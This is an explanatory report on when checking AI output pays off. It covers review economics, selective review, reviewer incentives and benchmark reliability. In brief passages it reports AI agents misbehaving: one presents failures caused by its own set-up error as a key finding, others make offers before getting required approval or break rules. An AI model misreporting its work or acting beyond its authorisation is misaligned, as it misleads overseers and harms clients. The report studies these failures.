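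In general, a checker who believes the error rate is *m* times lower than it is loses *κ*(*m* − 1 − ln *m*) minutes per draft, provided they still check a little. A checker who overestimates the error rate by a factor of ten loses 7 minutes per draft, about a fifth of the loss from underestimating it by the same factor. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models how workers' misjudgments of an AI system's abilities affect their effort, and so whether a more capable system improves the joint result.

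Lijo tested this on AI reviewers. The drafts were one-page briefs with nine figures for three companies, taken from quarterly financial filings. Some had one planted error, such as a number from the wrong quarter. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up any line in the filings. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures saved time on average when more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong.

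In one comparison, 30% of the draft briefs contained an error. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, the reviewer always checked, and no errors got through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. By the stated values, the reviewer saved 21 minutes per brief, while the client lost 135 minutes.

The reviewer always corrected the error after looking up a line that exposed it, so the false 3% figure caused harm by stopping the reviewer from looking. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's track record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

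Under Lijo's model, checking should have risen gradually with the error rate. But in 96% of the reviews where he stated the true rate, the AI model checked either none or all of the nine figures, switching from none to all somewhere between error rates of 2% and 5%, much as Deming's rule recommends. The test involved only one AI model, whose instructions stated the costs, so it is weak evidence of how people behave. Still, where companies have one AI model check another's work, a line in the prompt such as "this system is 97% accurate" could stop the checking.

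### Earning the right not to check

A company can safely stop checking only if it knows the error rate is below its threshold. Lijo calculates that 95% confidence in a rate below 0.85% requires 352 thorough audits in a row without an error, or about three divided by the threshold. The audits have to cover the kind of work the system will do, and the company has to start again with each new model version.

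A company that processes 1,000 invoices a month could finish 352 audits in under two weeks. A firm that reviews two contracts a day would need 176 working days, and the vendor would probably have replaced the model by then.

Good systems often fail this test. If the true error rate is 0.5%, which is below the threshold, the chance of 352 clean audits in a row is only 17% (0.995^352). If one error turns up, the company needs about 560 audits in total to reach the same confidence. When the threshold is low, proving that a system needs no checking can cost more than the company would save by not checking it.

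In Lijo's experiment, the break-even error rate was 4.5%, so 67 audits without an error would be enough to show that review wasn't worth its cost. The small model that wrote the drafts made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. Using that model with a reviewer cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having a stronger model write the briefs alone, and the reviewer caught nothing. The company in Lijo's scenario could have dropped the review, but it would have known this only after checking the 140 briefs.

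### Checking only the doubtful cases

If a system's confidence is correlated with its accuracy, a company can group outputs by confidence and apply Deming's rule to each group separately. This approach, called selective review, trades off the fraction of outputs a person inspects against the errors that go uncaught.

Suppose a system processes 1,000 invoices, gets 100 wrong, and sorts them by confidence into four groups:

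- very high: 500 invoices, 5 of them wrong
- high: 300 invoices, 15 wrong
- medium: 150 invoices, 40 wrong
- low: 50 invoices, 40 wrong

A check takes 2 minutes and finds any error, fixing an error takes 10 minutes, and an escaped error costs 100.

| Groups a clerk checks | Review share | Escaped errors | Total minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 100 | 10,000 |
| Low | 5% | 60 | 6,500 |
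| Low and medium | 20% | 20 | 3,200 |
| Low, medium and high | 50% | 5 | 2,450 |
| All | 100% | 0 | 3,000 |

Checking half the invoices takes the least time overall. The break-even error rate is 2/(100 − 10), or 2.2%, and only the very-high-confidence group, with an error rate of 1%, falls below it. If an escaped error took 1,000 minutes to deal with, the clerk should check everything. If it took 30, checking the low and medium groups would be enough.

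Without a useful confidence signal, the clerk would have to check 95% of the invoices to bring escaped errors down to 5. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) measured the share of document work in finance that needed review to keep escaped errors within 1%. The share was 100% for tools that stated no confidence and 49% for tools that had to state their confidence and cite sources.

The table uses error counts that a company does not have when it chooses a cut-off, so the share of cases sent for review looks smaller than it will be in use. Ahuja therefore sets the cut-off on half of the cases and applies it to the other half.

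Selective review also hides the errors it misses. If nobody opens the 500 invoices in the most confident group, the company won't notice when that group's error rate rises from 1% to 5%. A clerk could check a random sample, but at a 1% error rate, 50 invoices would include at least one of the group's 5 errors only about 41% of the time, so the company has to pool samples over several months to learn much about the error rate.

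Having people work with the AI's predictions on every case may also add little. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that the best arrangement automates the cases where the AI is confident and gives people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added a negligible benefit over just automating the confident cases. People also put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident.

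### Checking food benefits

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households in the United States buy food. State agencies work out who qualifies and for how much. Under a 2025 law, states will have to pay part of the benefits from October 2027 if their payment error rate (overpayments plus underpayments as a share of benefits) is 6% or more. Some could owe hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Experienced staff can check cases before any money goes out, but states don't have enough staff to check every case.

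Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated three ways of choosing what to check, using federal audit records from 2024:

- *Risk scores.* A statistical model ranks cases by how likely they are to contain an error. Staff then check whole categories, such as earned income, in the riskiest cases. Each check takes 10 minutes and corrects the errors in that category half the time.
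- *AI flags.* A language model reads each case file and flags specific discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a pay stub. Checking a flag takes 5 minutes, and staff correct 80% of the real errors they check.
- *Both.* Staff check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search the cases without flags.

The AI model in the simulation flags 80% of the errors that are visible in the file, and one flag in five is false. It can't detect errors that leave no trace in the file, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned.

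Of the 27 jurisdictions at or above 6%, the combined method brought 26 below the threshold, risk scores alone 25, and AI flags alone 19. Where both the combined method and risk scores alone reached the target, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much.

The simulation's assumptions largely explain this gap. A flag leads to a corrected error 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so staff spend about 8 minutes per correction. When a risk score prompts the search instead, a correction takes 200 minutes if one in ten of the searched categories contains an error. Even if only one in five flags were real, staff would spend about 31 minutes per correction, still far less time than with risk scores. A false flag wastes five minutes, and a missed error leaves the payment as it was. An AI system that adds a check to human work can be useful with a much lower success rate than one that replaces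 the work.

The 64% also caps the share of visible errors that flags can fix, however many staff a state hires. In Massachusetts, the AI flags ran out before the state reached 6%, and staff had to search for the rest. When Chohlas-Wood varied which kinds of errors the AI could see, flags alone brought 14 to 27 jurisdictions below the threshold.

Nobody has shown that a language model can flag SNAP errors this well. The simulation also leaves out the cost of building the system and may overstate how long ordinary checking takes. It allows 20 minutes, but experienced staff in one state checked both earned and unearned income in under 5. Chohlas-Wood reports that the combined method still costs less in most jurisdictions when checks are faster, but a pilot with real case files would be more convincing.

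### When the checker stops looking

These calculations all assume that a reviewer finds errors at a steady rate. But Naito (2026) argues in *Flow-by-Flow* that reviewers check less when errors are rare and miss a larger share of them. Studies of people searching images have found this effect, though Lijo's experiment could not test it.

Suppose reviewers catch 90% of errors when one output in ten is wrong, but only 60% when one in a hundred is. A model with a tenth of the errors then reduces the errors that get past review from 1% of outputs to 0.4%. A company that assumed reviewers would still catch 90% would have expected 0.1%, a quarter of the actual rate.

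Motivating reviewers to check carefully adds to the cost. Suppose a careful check costs a reviewer $1 worth of effort, and the company pays a bonus for each correct output. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises the chance of the bonus by ten percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $10 to make checking worthwhile for the reviewer. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the bonus has to be at least $100, and the company pays it on almost every output, including those the reviewer never looked at.

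Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, firms may respond by delaying adoption of better AI, letting the AI work alone and accepting some failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people alert. Oversight costs less if people can tell where the AI is likely to fail, because they need to concentrate only on those cases.

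Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that under any payment scheme based only on accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. Under simple schemes, such as a fixed bonus per correct output, it grows at least in proportion to 1 divided by the error rate.

One proposed way to keep reviewers checking carefully is to plant errors. The company alters a small share of the AI's outputs, on tasks where it already knows the answer, and pays reviewers a bonus for each planted error they correct. If 5% of outputs contain a planted error and the bonus is $20, a careful check earns the reviewer $1 on average, however good the AI is. The planted errors have to look like the AI's natural mistakes, or reviewers will learn to spot them and ignore the rest. The company also has to keep planted errors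 from reaching customers.

The proof assumes that the company can't observe effort. That is true of how hard a reviewer thinks about a contract, but less true of whether they opened it. A company that logs which documents reviewers open can pay them directly for checking, although they may open a document without reading it.

### Running out of reviewers

Even well-paid, attentive reviewers have limited hours. Naito's constraint is that the number of outputs multiplied by the time needed to check each one must not exceed the reviewers' available time. When it does, they either leave some outputs unchecked or check each one less thoroughly.

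For example, a review team with 200 hours a month can spend 12 minutes checking each of 1,000 drafts. If an AI system helps their colleagues produce 3,000 drafts, the team has 4 minutes for each. With a 10% error rate in both cases, Lijo's search formula (*κ* = 5 minutes) predicts that the number of errors the team misses will rise fifteenfold, from about 9 a month to about 135.

Naito cites evidence that when a promotion gives patent examiners fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

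Naito also considers what happens if the amount of work to review grows by a fixed percentage each year while the number of reviewers grows by a fixed amount. Reviewers then always fall behind eventually, and hiring more delays this only briefly. If the workload grows 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays it by 2.6 years. This scenario fits patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone can submit more work. A company, however, can limit its AI system's drafts to the number its staff can check.

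## What tests of AI systems on office work have measured

To work out whether an AI system saves time, a company needs to know how often it succeeds, how long its output takes to check and how long the work takes by hand. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) provides all three for a wide range of office work. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience and based on their own work. Most tasks include files to read.

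For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabeled deliverables from a model and a professional. The professionals estimated that they needed an average of 404 minutes per task. The graders took 109 minutes to assess a deliverable.

GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, finished in about four and a half minutes, which makes it 90 times faster than the professionals if nobody reads what it produces. Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated a more realistic figure. An expert waits for the output, reviews it, and does the task by hand if the output isn't good enough. They counted an output as good enough if graders preferred it to the professional's, which happened 39% of the time for GPT-5. The average time per task is then

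4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The expert works 1.12 times as fast with GPT-5 as without it. If the expert keeps asking for new versions until one is good enough, the average time falls to 291 minutes and the speedup rises to 1.39.

The retry figure is calculated as if every new version had the same 39% chance of success. Patwardhan and colleagues think this underestimates GPT-5, because the expert would improve the instructions between tries. But if GPT-5 fails some tasks every time, the figure is too favorable.

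A 39% success rate is far below any bar that consultants propose, yet on these figures it saves time. Checking takes about a quarter as long as doing the work, so the break-even success rate is only 28%. GPT-4o, an older model with a 12.5% success rate, falls below it and would slow the expert down. The same formula shows what a better model would bring, if checking still took 109 minutes:

| Outputs that are good enough | Speedup with one try |
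| --- | --- |
| 39% | 1.1 |
| 60% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 2.1 |
| 90% | 2.6 |
| 99% | 3.4 |
| 100% | 3.6 |

The last row shows Lijo's ceiling. A model that is right 90% of the time and whose output takes half as long to check would give a speedup of about 4.1, more than a perfect model would give with the full checking time.

### What counts as a success

The 39% depends on a demanding definition, since an output can lose to an experienced professional's and still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 outputs that had lost, and they most often rated them acceptable but weaker than the human version. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and about 23% favored GPT-5's version.

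If only bad and catastrophic outputs count as failures, GPT-5 succeeded on roughly 82% of tasks (1 − 0.29 × 0.61), and the speedup rises from 1.12 to about 2.2, even though the outputs don't change. The same model would therefore meet most thresholds at a company that needs serviceable work and miss them at a company that sells excellent work.

About 3% of GPT-5's losing outputs, or nearly 2% of everything it produced, were catastrophic, a category that includes insulting a customer, giving the wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their speedup calculation leaves out the cost of such mistakes. Skipping the review would save a company about 400 minutes per task, but the catastrophic outputs alone would cancel that saving if each did damage worth more than about 370 hours of work, which seems likely for a wrong diagnosis.

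Two expert graders agreed on which deliverable was better only 71% of the time. Choosing between two decent memos is harder than spotting an unacceptable one, but a success rate based on such choices still depends heavily on the graders' taste.

The models tested on GDPval are from 2025, and newer ones do better on similar work. Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026) write in *CoworkerBench* that models now approach or beat professionals on technical tasks, meaning those where the goal, the materials and the authority to act are all given. GDPval's prompts supply nearly all of these. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave it prompts less than half as long, which left out details such as where to find a figure in the files.

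### Work that a colleague would send back

Epoch's Automation Reports test models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and a model has to gather the context itself. In February 2026, one Epoch researcher tried to automate his own job, and the AI failed every task. By October, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the checklist items.

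Hong and colleagues warn that succeeding on 65% of the items does not mean being 65% of the way to automation, because the models may be succeeding mainly on the easy ones. For example, the models could propose promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

Two of the failures differ greatly in how hard they would be to catch. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but produced a chart with far too much information on it, which anyone who opened the file would see. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader would have to check the experiment's set-up to discover that the limit had caused the failures, and a busy reader might well publish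 the finding.

In the November round that Hong reported, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short too, although they top Epoch's index of general capability.

Epoch is a small research institute whose tasks tend to involve judgment and design, so the 65% is weak evidence of how well a model would handle payroll. The grading is also strict, because a model passes only if it meets every item, and people probably miss an item occasionally too.

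### Half of a week's work

METR's time horizon measures the length of task an agent can manage. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts an agent's success rate from the time people need for a task, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%. For GPT-5, these were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to figures that tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

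Few businesses would accept a 50% success rate, and METR doesn't suggest that they should. The 50% point is the easiest part of the curve to estimate, because the agent succeeds at many tasks on one side of it and fails at many on the other. This makes it suitable for measuring how fast AI is improving. In a note METR published nine months after the original paper, one of its main authors called the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought" and warned that a horizon of some number of hours does not mean people can delegate every shorter task. Some tasks where reliability is critical and results are hard to verify need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating.

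The 80% figure also depends on the 50% one, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, its position and its steepness. If an agent gets better at very long tasks, the curve flattens to fit the new successes, and the estimated 80% horizon can fall even though the agent is no worse at short tasks.

METR does not report a 99% horizon. To measure one, it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length. The tasks would have to be very short, which makes it hard to measure how long people take to do them. Almost none of the tasks could be faulty. If 2% were impossible because of a set-up mistake, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

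Faulty tasks are common enough to affect test results. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service test, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Ahuja, who tested AI tools on financial documents, found that one answer key was wrong. Two models had lost marks for correct answers, and a third looked perfect because it made the same mistake as the key. Every automated check had passed, and Ahuja found the error only because a result looked implausible.

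When METR ran a GPT-5 agent repeatedly on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solves the mixed tasks half the time, its success rate on a single run is 50%. Retrying would raise the share of tasks solved to at most two-thirds, and the agent would solve about 34% of the tasks five times in a row.

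A company could hand over the reliable third if it could recognise those tasks in advance, but METR's figures don't show how.

### Longer tasks and wider error bars

By early 2026, METR's tasks were too easy to measure the best models reliably. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later labeled all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

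METR's time horizon trend is more certain than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the differences between individuals, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That error would matter less to a forecaster, who mostly needs the trend, than to a company that wants to know whether an agent can handle a four-hour job.

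*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

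If that is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, we can infer little from it about 99% reliability. As Ord noted, two curves that fit METR's data about equally well can give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of about 20, and METR has too few tasks to decide between them.

The models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Laboratories can train a model by trial and error on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, but this is much harder when success is vague or takes months to show.

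Software can check only part of most office work. It can confirm that an invoice total matches the purchase order, but not that a letter to an angry supplier struck the right tone.

METR's main time horizons come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and METR expects horizons to differ enormously across the economy. In a follow-up with 2025 models, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking. An agent with a ten-hour horizon in software would have had a horizon of 6 to 15 minutes on such tasks. A lot of accounting is still done by clicking through old programs. Models have since become better at using screens, so the gap may have narrowed.

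METR's tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions, so the timings are for people new to the job. An employee who already knows the files would be faster. When METR's researchers judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests, the agents' success rates dropped substantially.

A longer horizon doesn't reduce human work in proportion, either. According to the METR note, an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take longer to fix. In the break-even calculation, the cost of a repair therefore rises along with the success rate.

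### Running the same task again

A time horizon averages over tasks and runs, so it can improve while results still vary from one run to the next. Rabanser and colleagues measured that variation and other aspects of reliability separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. In the set of 26 airline tasks, an agent deals with simulated customers and changes bookings or issues refunds.

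Each agent did each task five times. The researchers then reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields. Robustness is the success rate under the changed conditions divided by the ordinary success rate, capped at 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 60% when the request is reworded scores 0.75. To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent after each task how confident it was. To measure safety, they had a language model look for broken rules, such as a wrong charge.

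Over two years of releases, the combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability rose only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness wherever a model's settings allowed. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to approach a task.

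The same task could also use very different amounts of computing from one run to the next, especially on GAIA, which makes budgeting harder for a company that pays by use.

The newest models did improve on other measures. They broke far fewer rules, and most of the remaining violations were minor, though incorrect charges and refunds were still the most common kind. Most models coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but many still had trouble with rephrased requests, and the newest were only modestly better at handling them. In ordinary software, by contrast, a crashed database is a worse problem than a customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

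Consistency scores may have risen only slightly in two years partly because models have begun to solve harder tasks some of the time. The score averages (2*p* − 1)² over tasks, where *p* is the success rate on a task, so an agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect 1. A model that starts to solve a task its predecessor never solved will score lower on it until it succeeds nearly always. If successes rise from none in five runs to three, the score for that task drops from 1 to 0.04, though most users would call that progress. Pass^k doesn't have this problem because it rewards only repeated success.

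Barres and colleagues report pass^k for some of the newest models. In their test, an agent spends a simulated working day in one of 60 occupations, with email, chat and a calendar, and language models play its colleagues. The tasks are easy, such as updating a schedule, and the hard part is knowing whose approval is needed, what to tell a customer and when to wait.

The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting, passed 68% of tasks on a single run. Over three runs, it passed 84% of tasks at least once and 50% all three times. If every run had an independent 68% chance of passing each task, these figures would have been about 97% and 32%, so the agent failed partly at random and partly on tasks that were consistently hard for it.

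In one task the agent worked as a programming director at a television station, where a network broadcast had displaced an advertiser's show. It had to get the sales manager's written approval before offering the advertiser a new slot. It did everything right in one of three runs. In the other two it made the offer first, and in one of those it tried to withdraw the offer after the message had reached the advertiser. A retry would not have helped, which is why Barres and colleagues emphasise success in every run over success in the best one.

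On average across the models, agents passed 93% of the checks on technical matters and 61% of those that called for discretion and fairness. With more reasoning, agents failed to take required actions 30% less often, but did things they should not have done only 10% less often. A model's general capability predicted how well it did on most checks, but was a weak predictor of whether it would keep information confidential.

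Professionals who worked through the same simulated days did worse than the average agent on everything except discretion, where they scored about the same. An employer who rejects the agent for its indiscretion might be holding it to a standard that new staff would also fail.

The researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four strong models had failed at least once, and selected 100 from more than 3,300. The 50% is therefore not an estimate for office work in general, on which agents presumably do better.

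### Calibration and discrimination

When failures are partly random, a company would like the system to flag them. How well it can do this depends on its stated confidence, which can be good in one sense and useless in another.

*Calibration* measures how closely a system's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. Rabanser and colleagues group tasks by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each group, average the gaps weighted by group size, and subtract the result from 1. Suppose a system handles 1,000 invoices. Its stated confidence is 95% on 800 of them, and it gets 760 right, so the gap is zero. Its stated confidence is 90% on the other 200, and it gets 140 right, or 70%, so the gap is 20 points. Its calibration score is 1 − (0.2 × 0.20), or 0.96.

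*Discrimination* is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. The same system scores 0.72.

A system that stated 90% confidence on every invoice and got 90% right would be perfectly calibrated. Its discrimination would be only 0.5, the same as a coin toss, because its confidence would be identical for the invoices it got right and those it got wrong. A clerk could not use that confidence to choose which invoices to check. Discrimination therefore matters much more for selective review, and a company can correct poor calibration afterwards by comparing stated confidence with results.

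Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Vendors can therefore truthfully advertise better-calibrated models even if people still have to check the same share of outputs.

A good triage system needs a high discrimination score. In the earlier example, where a clerk checked half of 1,000 invoices and caught 95 of the 100 errors, the score was about 0.89. Most tools have scored well below that in tests.

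### Passing a demonstration

Ahuja, an independent researcher, measured discrimination in financial document work as part of a broader question, which was how many AI tools that look good in a demonstration would be fit for daily use. The study covered six workflows. They included extracting set fields from fund documents, screening names against a list, reconciling a balance with a log of transactions and summarising a long filing. Four models did each workflow in three set-ups:

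- *Plain*: the tool does the task.
- *Citing*: it also quotes the source passage for each answer, states its confidence and declines when the document doesn't support an answer.
- *Self-checking*: it then rereads its output against the source and corrects it.

Each of the 72 combinations ran three times. A combination passed the demonstration bar if it got one case completely right in one run, which is what a steering committee typically sees. The production bar had four criteria. Fifty-seven combinations passed the demonstration bar and 32 passed the production bar. The table shows why 25 passed only the demonstration bar.

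| Production criterion | Requirement | Failed this | Failed only this |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | At least 99% of items right over all cases and runs | 22 | 2 |
| Reproducibility | Same output when the same input runs again | 8 | 3 |
| Groundedness | At least 95% of quoted passages really appear in the source | 6 | 0 |
| Detectability | Discrimination of at least 0.70 | 15 | 0 |

These results partly support using a simple accuracy threshold. A 99% accuracy threshold alone would have stopped 22 of the 25, and the other three failed only on reproducibility. Measuring accuracy over many cases and repeated runs already captures much of what a demonstration misses. The 99% figure is one practitioner's choice, as Ahuja acknowledges, and is probably too strict for work that is quick to check.

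Accuracy depended heavily on the task. All four models extracted predefined fields without error in every set-up. Reconciliation accuracy averaged 80%, and one open-weight model got only 32% of reconciliation items right, compared with 93% across all workflows. When asked whether a balance reconciled, it did about as well as chance, and it found the correct amount of the discrepancy much less often. A model that is guessing has a fair chance of appearing competent on a yes-or-no question.

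The study's most useful number is the share of output a person must check to keep escaped errors within 1%. That share was 100% for the plain tools, 49% for the citing tools and 44% for the self-checking tools. The plain tools got 100% because of the study's method. A tool that states no confidence gives a reviewer no way to rank its answers, so Ahuja counts all of them as needing review, even if the tool never makes an error. A company that had tested such a tool thoroughly could reasonably check a small sample instead. Part of the drop to 49% therefore comes from easy work that already needed little checking.

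The cut-off that kept errors within the 1% limit on half of the cases let through more than 1% on the other half in 3 of 20 combinations for the citing tools and 4 of 20 for the self-checking tools. Average discrimination was 0.63 for the citing tools, below Ahuja's threshold of 0.70. For summaries of real filings it was 0.52, which is almost useless.

The tools that cited sources got 94.8% of items right and the plain ones got 96.2%, a difference small enough to be chance. The self-checking step took 2.3 times as long as the plain set-up and did not detectably improve accuracy, though more of the quoted passages were real.

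This is one author's study with modest samples. In four of the six workflows, a script generated the documents so that the right answers were certain. These documents have no coffee stains, crooked scans or paragraphs that contradict each other, and Ahuja expects real documents to give worse results.

### A company's own files

Even a perfect score on these tests would not establish 99% reliability. By the same arithmetic as for clean audits, it would show with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1.4% for GDPval's 220 graded tasks, 1.8% for GAIA, 3% for the simulated workdays and 11% for the 26 airline tasks. Running each task five times gives more information about consistency but doesn't test the system on new kinds of task.

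The limits also apply only if a company's work resembles the test. GDPval's graded set has five tasks for each occupation, so an insurer that wants to automate one kind of claim might find no similar task. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the makers of a rival test, objects to the selection for another reason. It argues that a test should concentrate on fields where advanced models will matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity, instead of spreading its tasks by share of GDP. That may be a good way to follow the best models, but it makes the test even less like accounts payable work.

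Benchmark scores can understate or overstate how well AI does office work. METR's developers mostly write tasks that models can't do yet, and the simulated workdays exclude anything that all four screening models always got right, so routine work should go better than the scores suggest. But the tests also use clean documents and complete instructions, which make scores higher than they would be on messier work. A company can't tell which effect is larger without a test on its own material.

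Scores also depend on how the model is set up. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by about five percentage points with a prompt that told it, among other things, to convert its documents to images and check them before submitting. Rabanser and colleagues used a single set-up for each benchmark and note that another could give quite different results. A company buys a model inside a vendor's product, with that vendor's prompts and tools, and no published score measures that combination.

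A trial on past cases avoids most of these problems. An accounts department could take several hundred of last year's invoices, including bad scans, and run each three times. Ahuja notes that repeating runs and checking whether quoted passages exist costs almost nothing. Comparing the postings with those in the ledger gives a success rate, and comparing the three runs measures consistency. Whoever would have to approve the output should do the checking and time it, because the break-even rate depends on checking time as much as on the errors.

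The ledger is an imperfect answer key because the clerks who filled it in also made mistakes. When the system and the ledger disagree, someone has to check the invoice to see which is wrong. If the clerks made errors on 3% of invoices, a flawless system would appear only 97% accurate.

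## Experiments in which people work with an imperfect AI

A trial on past invoices shows how often a system is right, but not whether clerks will catch its mistakes, let them through, or change correct postings to wrong ones. Psychologists were studying how people respond to imperfect automation decades before language models existed, mostly with pilots and machine operators who had to decide whether to believe an alarm.

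### Alarms that are right 70 percent of the time

In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon collected 35 results from 20 earlier studies of diagnostic aids, which tell people things such as whether an engine is overheating. For each result, they compared the aid's reliability, meaning its success rate per diagnosis, with how much better or worse people did with the aid than without it. A straight line fitted to the results crossed zero at a reliability of about 70%. With less reliable aids, people tended to do worse than with no aid.

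An aid that everyone ignored could do little harm, so the losses must come mostly from people who follow bad advice. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports that when an aid is more reliable than the person, the person does better with it than alone, but not as well as if they always followed it. It also reports that people depend on an aid less as it gets worse, but that below a success rate of about 75% they may still follow it when they would do better to ignore it. For example, someone who is right 85% of the time alone, and who follows a 70% aid in half of all cases, is right only 77.5% of the time.

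The effect of reliability was stronger when people had a second task to do at the same time. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, studied where pilots looked while they flew simulated drones with imperfect diagnostic aids. A pilot who checks a gauge has to look away from something else, so trusting the aid saves attention. A clerk with 300 invoices to process has a similar reason to trust an AI system.

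Later experiments cast doubt on a fixed 70% figure, because aids with the same success rate can do different amounts of harm. *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007) found that an aid prone to false alarms hurt performance more than one prone to missing events. Frequent false alarms made people less willing to act on an alarm and less willing to relax when the aid was silent. The harm also depends on how easily users can see the aid's errors. After a long run without failures, people watch an aid less closely and are more likely to miss its first mistake.

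False alarms are hard to avoid when the problem being detected is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 invoices are fraudulent, and a detector correctly classifies 90% of the fraudulent invoices and 90% of the honest ones. It flags 9 fraudulent invoices and 99 honest ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct.

There are good reasons to doubt that the 75% threshold applies to written work. An alarm has two possible outputs, so a 50% success rate can be no better than a coin toss. The threshold corresponds to a *d*′ ("d prime") of 1.35, a measure of how well a detector separates signals from noise, on which a coin toss scores 0. This calculation assumes that the detector misses events as often as it raises false alarms. In that case, *d*′ is twice 0.674, because 75% of a normal distribution lies below the point 0.674 standard deviations above its mean.

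That kind of scale doesn't apply to contract summaries. A model that writes an acceptable summary half the time does far better than chance, because there are countless ways to write a bad one. The user can also reject a bad summary and lose only the time it took to read. According to the GDPval calculation, GPT-5 saved experts time with a success rate of 39%.

The alarm research is more relevant to AI systems that only raise flags, such as a tool that looks for duplicate invoices. Even for these systems, it matters how much time users have to check each flag. The pilots had little time to verify an alert, but the SNAP caseworkers in Chohlas-Wood's simulation could spend five minutes on each flag. With that much time, a tool whose flags are mostly wrong can still be worth using. Agents that work without approval are different again, because they may send an email before anyone has a chance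 to question their work.

### Consultants with GPT-4

In the first experiments with language models, the tools produced large gains. Peng and colleagues reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) that programmers who used GitHub Copilot finished a task 56% faster. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave professionals short writing tasks. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time and earned grades 18% higher.

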